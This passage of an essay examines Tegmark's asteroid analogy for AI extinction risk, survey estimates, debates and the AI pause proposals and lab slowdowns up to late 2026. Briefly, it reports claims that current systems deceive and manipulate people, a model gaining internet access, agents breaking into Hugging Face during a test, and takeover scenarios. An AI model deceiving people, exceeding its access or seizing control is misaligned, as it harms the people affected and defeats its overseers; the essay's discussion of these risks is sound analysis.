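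Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the 20,000 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view, and that some required people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answer to such a question could lead to an alarming headline.

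This objection applies directly to the 48% figure. A researcher who thinks such machines have a 20% chance of ever existing, and sees a 10% chance of disaster if they do, puts the risk from them at 2% but would count as saying 10% in Tegmark's sentence. The objection doesn't apply to the two narrower questions from 2022, which were about future AI in general and assumed no particular level of capability. Dietterich's refusal is also a small piece of evidence about non-response bias, since he declined to take part because of his sceptical opinions.

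Others complained about what the survey left out. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the six venues didn't include the main conferences on AI ethics. Some researchers distrust the survey because AI Impacts has taken money from funders in effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk high priority. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

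Dietterich's last point, that most respondents probably don't do anything like a careful risk analysis, seems to me the hardest to answer. Grace more or less agrees. She writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but that they are valuable because they disprove the claim, once common, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

Tegmark could accurately have written that about half the respondents to a 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if machines come to surpass people at every task, and that 17% of the researchers contacted had responded. That wording is clumsier but still startling. He might also have mentioned that the respondents' combined forecast gave even odds of such machines by 2059, 37 years after the survey. Tegmark instead told his readers that superintelligence was closer than most people's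 retirement.

### An asteroid that nobody has seen

Even if the 10% were exactly right, the comparison would still have a problem, because astronomers and AI researchers arrive at such numbers in different ways. Astronomers measure an asteroid's position night after night and calculate where it will go. Other astronomers can check the calculations, and their estimates converge as observations accumulate. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so researchers have nothing to track. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made this objection in July 2024, arguing that probabilities of extinction from AI express people's judgement and that nobody has a sound method for calculating them.

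The survey shows how AI risk differs from the asteroid. A quarter of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, while nearly half put it at 10% or more. If astronomers tracking the same asteroid disagreed that much, we'd conclude that they had made a serious mistake.

In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun goes further and compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe by "iterative refinement", and he expects them to do the same with AI. He thinks mistakes may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity. He considers the debate as pointless as "discussing the sex of angels" until somebody has a halfway credible design.

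In June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell debated Tegmark and Bengio at the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. According to Steven Byrnes (2023) in *Munk AI debate*, Tegmark and Bengio thought that superhuman AI might come in 5 to 20 years. LeCun thought that human-level AI might come in the same period, though from research like his own rather than from large language models. Only Mitchell put dangerous AI beyond the foreseeable future.

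LeCun and Tegmark mostly disagree about whether engineers will get to learn from their mistakes. Aeroplane engineers did, because a crash killed only the people on board and others could find out what went wrong. AI engineers will get no second attempt if Tegmark is right that a misaligned superintelligence would escape control and kill everybody, but they will get many if LeCun is right that the early failures will be small and instructive. The asteroid comparison presupposes Tegmark's view, since an asteroid of that size hits only once, and the turbojet comparison presupposes LeCun's.

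### The alien fleet

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sides with Tegmark on the risk, answered the complaint about missing calculations in a reply to Mitchell. He thought she wanted a mathematical model, tested against data, before she would take extinction seriously. He argued that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships coming closer to Earth every year, nobody could produce a validated model of whether the aliens would wipe us out, but it would still be absurd to call the chance negligible.

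This is a better comparison than Tegmark's, because the danger from the fleet depends on what its crew can do and what they want, and neither can be worked out from orbital mechanics. It shows that a risk can deserve attention before anyone can give a defensible estimate of its probability. But in Byrnes's example, the ships are already visible through a telescope. With AI, people can see systems getting more capable, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether those systems are the danger itself, precursors to it, or something else. His example rebuts the claim that the risk is obviously tiny, but it is consistent with any probability from 1% to 90%, so it doesn't support 10% in particular.

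He also argues that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would refuse to call it an existential threat because the date was so far off. A commenter on *Munk AI debate* answered that people would believe in the meteor because several space agencies would publish their calculations independently, and that AI forecasting has no comparable independent bodies. That seems right, and it helps explain the public's reaction without appealing to the denial and mockery that Tegmark complains of. People find it harder to act on experts' hunches than on their measurements, sometimes with good reason.

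### Somebody has to build it

The largest difference between the two threats is that an asteroid can arrive without human action, whereas superintelligence will exist only if people build it. This weakens the comparison but strengthens Tegmark's case for action, because developers need no new technology to refrain from training a model, while rockets sent to deflect an asteroid might miss. Getting every rival to hold back is still a hard problem.

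It also means that the odds depend on what people believe about them. Byrnes noticed that the debaters talked past each other on this point. LeCun argued that there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to admit the risk so that engineers would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outsider can see that fires seldom spread from street to street and conclude that they are no great danger, but they seldom spread because the fire chief thinks about them constantly. Similarly, LeCun could turn out to be right because enough people disagreed with him and worked on the problem.

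The asteroid comparison leaves out the possible benefits of AI. An ordinary asteroid offers nothing in return for the risk, but respondents to the 2022 survey, on average, gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome from high-level machine intelligence, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and a 14% chance to an extremely bad one. The film deals with this better than the essay's opening does, because its comet is full of valuable metals and people want to keep it. Tegmark's answer, that only aligned AI would bring the benefits, is reasonable, but it leaves a trade-off between getting them sooner and getting them safely, which an ordinary asteroid hardly presents.

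### Does it distract from present harms?

Mitchell argued in both her opening and closing statements at the Munk Debate that even talking about extinction draws attention away from problems AI is causing now, such as misinformation and bias. Van Erven made the same complaint about the survey, calling vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" for more urgent matters. Tegmark had already replied to this objection in his essay with his point about the asteroid and climate change.

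Byrnes thinks the argument proves too much, since by the same logic climate change distracts from obesity and obesity distracts from something else. He also thinks it assumes what it ought to show, because you have to settle how likely AI is to cause extinction before you can decide how much attention the risk deserves. If the chance is more than 10% within 50 years, as he believes, the risk deserves attention even if other serious problems get less of it, but if the chance is practically nil, it deserves none.

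He's right about that, but the same charge applies to Tegmark, whose answer works only for readers who already accept that there is an asteroid. To someone with Mitchell's view of the evidence, Tegmark is asking people to stop talking about climate change and focus on a threat there is no sign of.

Byrnes's first point is weaker. A reader objected that attention and money are limited, and that a government that spent billions on rescuing one man from Mars would be neglecting better causes. Byrnes agreed that priorities matter, but he didn't think Mitchell was trying to rank causes. He suspected the quarrel had more to do with status, because promoting a cause also promotes the people attached to it, and one group gains standing at another's expense. That may partly explain why the quarrel was heated, but not whether warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. Neither the debaters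 nor Byrnes offered much evidence on that question.

The two sets of problems overlap. Byrnes points out that large trained models are hard to inspect, which worsens the problems with both social media algorithms and out-of-control AI. Much of what the pause letter asked for besides the pause, including independent audits and liability for harm, would apply to a biased hiring system as readily as to a superintelligence.

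## What became of the pause that the essay defended?

Tegmark defends the pause on the grounds that alignment researchers "need more time". He argues that companies won't slow down on their own, because whichever does so first falls behind the others. He also thinks a country would gain nothing by winning, since the contest is "probably a suicide race" that only the machine can win.

### Why nobody wants to stop first

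A small game shows how these claims fit together. Suppose two rivals, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to race or pause. The numbers are all invented. Winning alone is worth 10, losing costs 10, and a tie or a joint pause is worth 0. If anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both rivals 100. Your expected result is then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
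|---|---|---|
| You pause | 0 | −10 − 90p |
| You race | 10 − 110p | −100p |

If your rival races, you do better by racing too, unless catastrophe is certain. Pausing on your own loses you the race and leaves the danger in place. If your rival pauses, racing is still better when p, the chance of catastrophe, is below 1/11 (about 9%), and pausing is better above that.

So when both sides put the risk below 9%, both race, even though each would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Above 9% a joint pause can hold, but so can a joint race, and the outcome depends on trust. If you think your rival will pause with probability q, pausing is the better choice only when q is greater than (1 − p)/10p:

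| Risk of catastrophe | How sure you must be that your rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty isn't enough |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | About 1% |

The 10% risk that Tegmark starts from is barely enough to persuade a company to stop, since a company that accepted that figure would still need to be 90% sure its rivals would stop too. The institute's demand that the pause be verifiable therefore matters at least as much as its six-month length. Verification wouldn't persuade critics like LeCun, who thinks the risk is negligible and wouldn't want to stop whatever rivals promised. Other critics accept that the risk is high but don't believe everyone would stop.

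The game also shows a tension between two of Tegmark's lines. If this is a suicide race, then "no player can pause alone" is nearly false, because a player who will die anyway loses little by dropping out. At a 90% risk, you lose only 1 by pausing while your rival races. Companies keep racing because they think the risk is lower, or because they think they would race more safely than anyone else.

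The game leaves out the second reason, because it gives every racer the same p. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post about Anthropic, Roger Dearnaley supposes an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. On those numbers, stopping alone is a bad bet even for a badly frightened company. But every company can believe that the odds are better if it is the one moving quickly.

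### "But China!"

According to Scandinavian Mind, the institute chose six months so that nobody would worry about giving China a head start. But the institute expected the safety work to take longer, so a pause that short might not make anyone much safer.

Tegmark gave a fuller answer on China in an interview that September, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He called the problem "overhyped" and said lobbyists like to invoke it. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control and is terrified that a Chinese company might build a superintelligence and overthrow it. In his view, each government therefore has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies first, and governments could then negotiate as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons.

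This argument is better than the essay's because it doesn't depend on either side being generous. The argument works only if the Chinese leadership thinks superintelligence would escape its control, because a government that expected to control superintelligence would have strong reason to want it first.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still finds the China objection persuasive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down instead, while the United States keeps its export controls and works with China on safety. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a six-month pause by American companies alone would use up at least half the lead, and Tegmark dismissed the objection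 too quickly.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. No American lead is that long, so he thinks a deal with China will probably be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. In the game, this means pausing first to raise your rival's confidence in you.

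### What happened in 2023

No leading lab paused. The closest any came was in April 2023, when Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. But he hadn't agreed to hold anything back, and he complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up.

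Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, which many had avoided for fear of being called Luddites. He thought the letter was an overwhelming success by that standard, and pointed to the Senate hearings that followed. That standard is much easier to meet than the letter's request that labs stop immediately, but it does match the essay, where he calls a broad conversation the first step towards deflecting the asteroid.

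Discussion of AI risk did grow. On 30 May 2023, five weeks after the essay, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whose companies had not agreed to the pause. The statement required no particular action from them, so they could admit that p was high without giving their rivals any reason to trust them.

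Governments did more. Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order, which required developers to share safety test results; the first global AI safety summit, where 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration; and the European Union's AI Act. He applauded these steps but thought the technology had moved faster. He concluded that lawmakers would have to impose safety on the companies.

### Tegmark's later campaigns

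In Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, Mathias Sundin argued that being able to imagine a disaster doesn't mean it will happen. He quoted a Swedish radio talk from August 2023 in which Tegmark said that AI would "probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon", and described this as a promise of certain doom with "no ifs or buts". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who had signed the pause letter, objected in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*. He pointed to the word "probably" and to the rest of the talk, in which Tegmark asked how people could change direction and hoped that a controlled superintelligence would cure all diseases.

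Häggström is right that "probably" doesn't mean certain doom, but it is much stronger than the 10% in the essay, which Tegmark had presented as other people's estimate. Anyone who took the essay as a guide to Tegmark's own view would have been surprised by the radio talk.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Tegmark accused the industry of distracting the world from the existential risk, and compared its lobbying to that of tobacco companies. The summit's agenda had widened from safety to include innovation and inclusion. Lobbying could explain the change, but so could governments' desire for the economic benefits.

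A year later, Tegmark asked companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence before they built one. He called this the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who had considered the chance that the first atomic bomb test would set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Tegmark and three MIT students estimated it at above 90% for a race to AGI. In the invented game, a probability that high makes pausing worthwhile even with almost no trust. But the calculation has the same weakness as the asteroid comparison, because AI companies have nothing like the measured nuclear physics that Compton could rely on.

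The Future of Life Institute changed its request in October 2025, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The prohibition has no time limit, which avoids the complaint that six months is too short, and it doesn't restrict ordinary AI products. *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban*, from Improve the News, a news site that Tegmark founded, summarises supporters' argument that today's systems already deceive and manipulate people in ways that researchers can't fully control, and that competition is pushing companies towards more dangerous ones. It is hard to know where to stop, because nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. The earlier pause at least used an existing system, GPT-4,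 for comparison.

### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leading companies were discussing slowdowns in public. In June, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules. More than 1,100 AI workers then signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that both companies endorsed, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*), but it left open when to use those tools.

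Companies then began to pause or delay some of their AI work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI's longer account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model.

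| | What stops | For how long | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause letter's request | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Every lab |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic |

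Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of these because no accident forced it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights before starting. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. So a company can pause alone, at least for six weeks. Amodei calls that "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

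The delay may do very little to change when AI becomes dangerous. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. While pretraining is stopped, Anthropic can keep looking for better methods to use when training starts again. The delay could still be worthwhile if it stops someone from stealing the weights.

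Amodei's other measure does better in the same model. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if companies did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants in law would postpone it by about four months. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

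Häggström was scathing about how little Amodei would slow down. In an earlier post, he had compared the race to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changes the offer to 85 km/h and repeats that the driver has to stop the car. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

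It is also unclear whether the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the same access as an employee, and such access could eventually make it possible to verify a pause.

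On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to the 2023 letter. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would bind the rivals together, which the separate pauses did not. But it is only a proposal, and the companies disagree about how to measure ability. OpenAI suggests using how well a model predicts text, which Kaplan says labs could easily game. The disagreement is a more technical version of Margaret Mitchell's complaint in 2023 that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

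### Does anybody talk about it now?

Tegmark complained in 2023 that companies, researchers and the media avoided the subject of superintelligence. That is no longer true. In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) describes the "tsunami of media attention" that this set off. The following month TIME published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), in which the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. His estimate is higher than the minimum that Tegmark cited for half of the respondents to a survey. There is now a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei cites.

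Some people still doubt that superintelligence is coming, but they are less likely to ignore the subject. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether it is possible, and he dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old trope of Silicon Valley futurists. He makes this argument publicly and at length, in reply to people who work at an AI company.

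The public is worried too. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold this view, while 8% think development is too slow. In September 2023, Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the figures don't show how much opinion has changed.

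None of this shows that the essay changed anyone's mind. By 2026, people had plenty of other reasons to worry, including much more capable systems, warnings from the companies' own staff, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Tegmark has moved on to what happens if humans lose control but aren't killed at once. In an October 2026 interview reported in InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he describes superintelligence as a new species that could copy itself and build its own factories. He says people keep horses because they like them or find them useful, but kill ants that get in the way. He imagines robots that want to cover California with data centres and treat residents who resist as a threat. This adds a little detail about the takeover, which he left out of the essay, but the scenario begins after the robots have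 taken control.

Tegmark still thinks competition keeps the companies from slowing down. According to Zazoom Social News' *Max Tegmark lancia l'allarme sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), he said at the end of October that Musk and Altman are prisoners of the same race.
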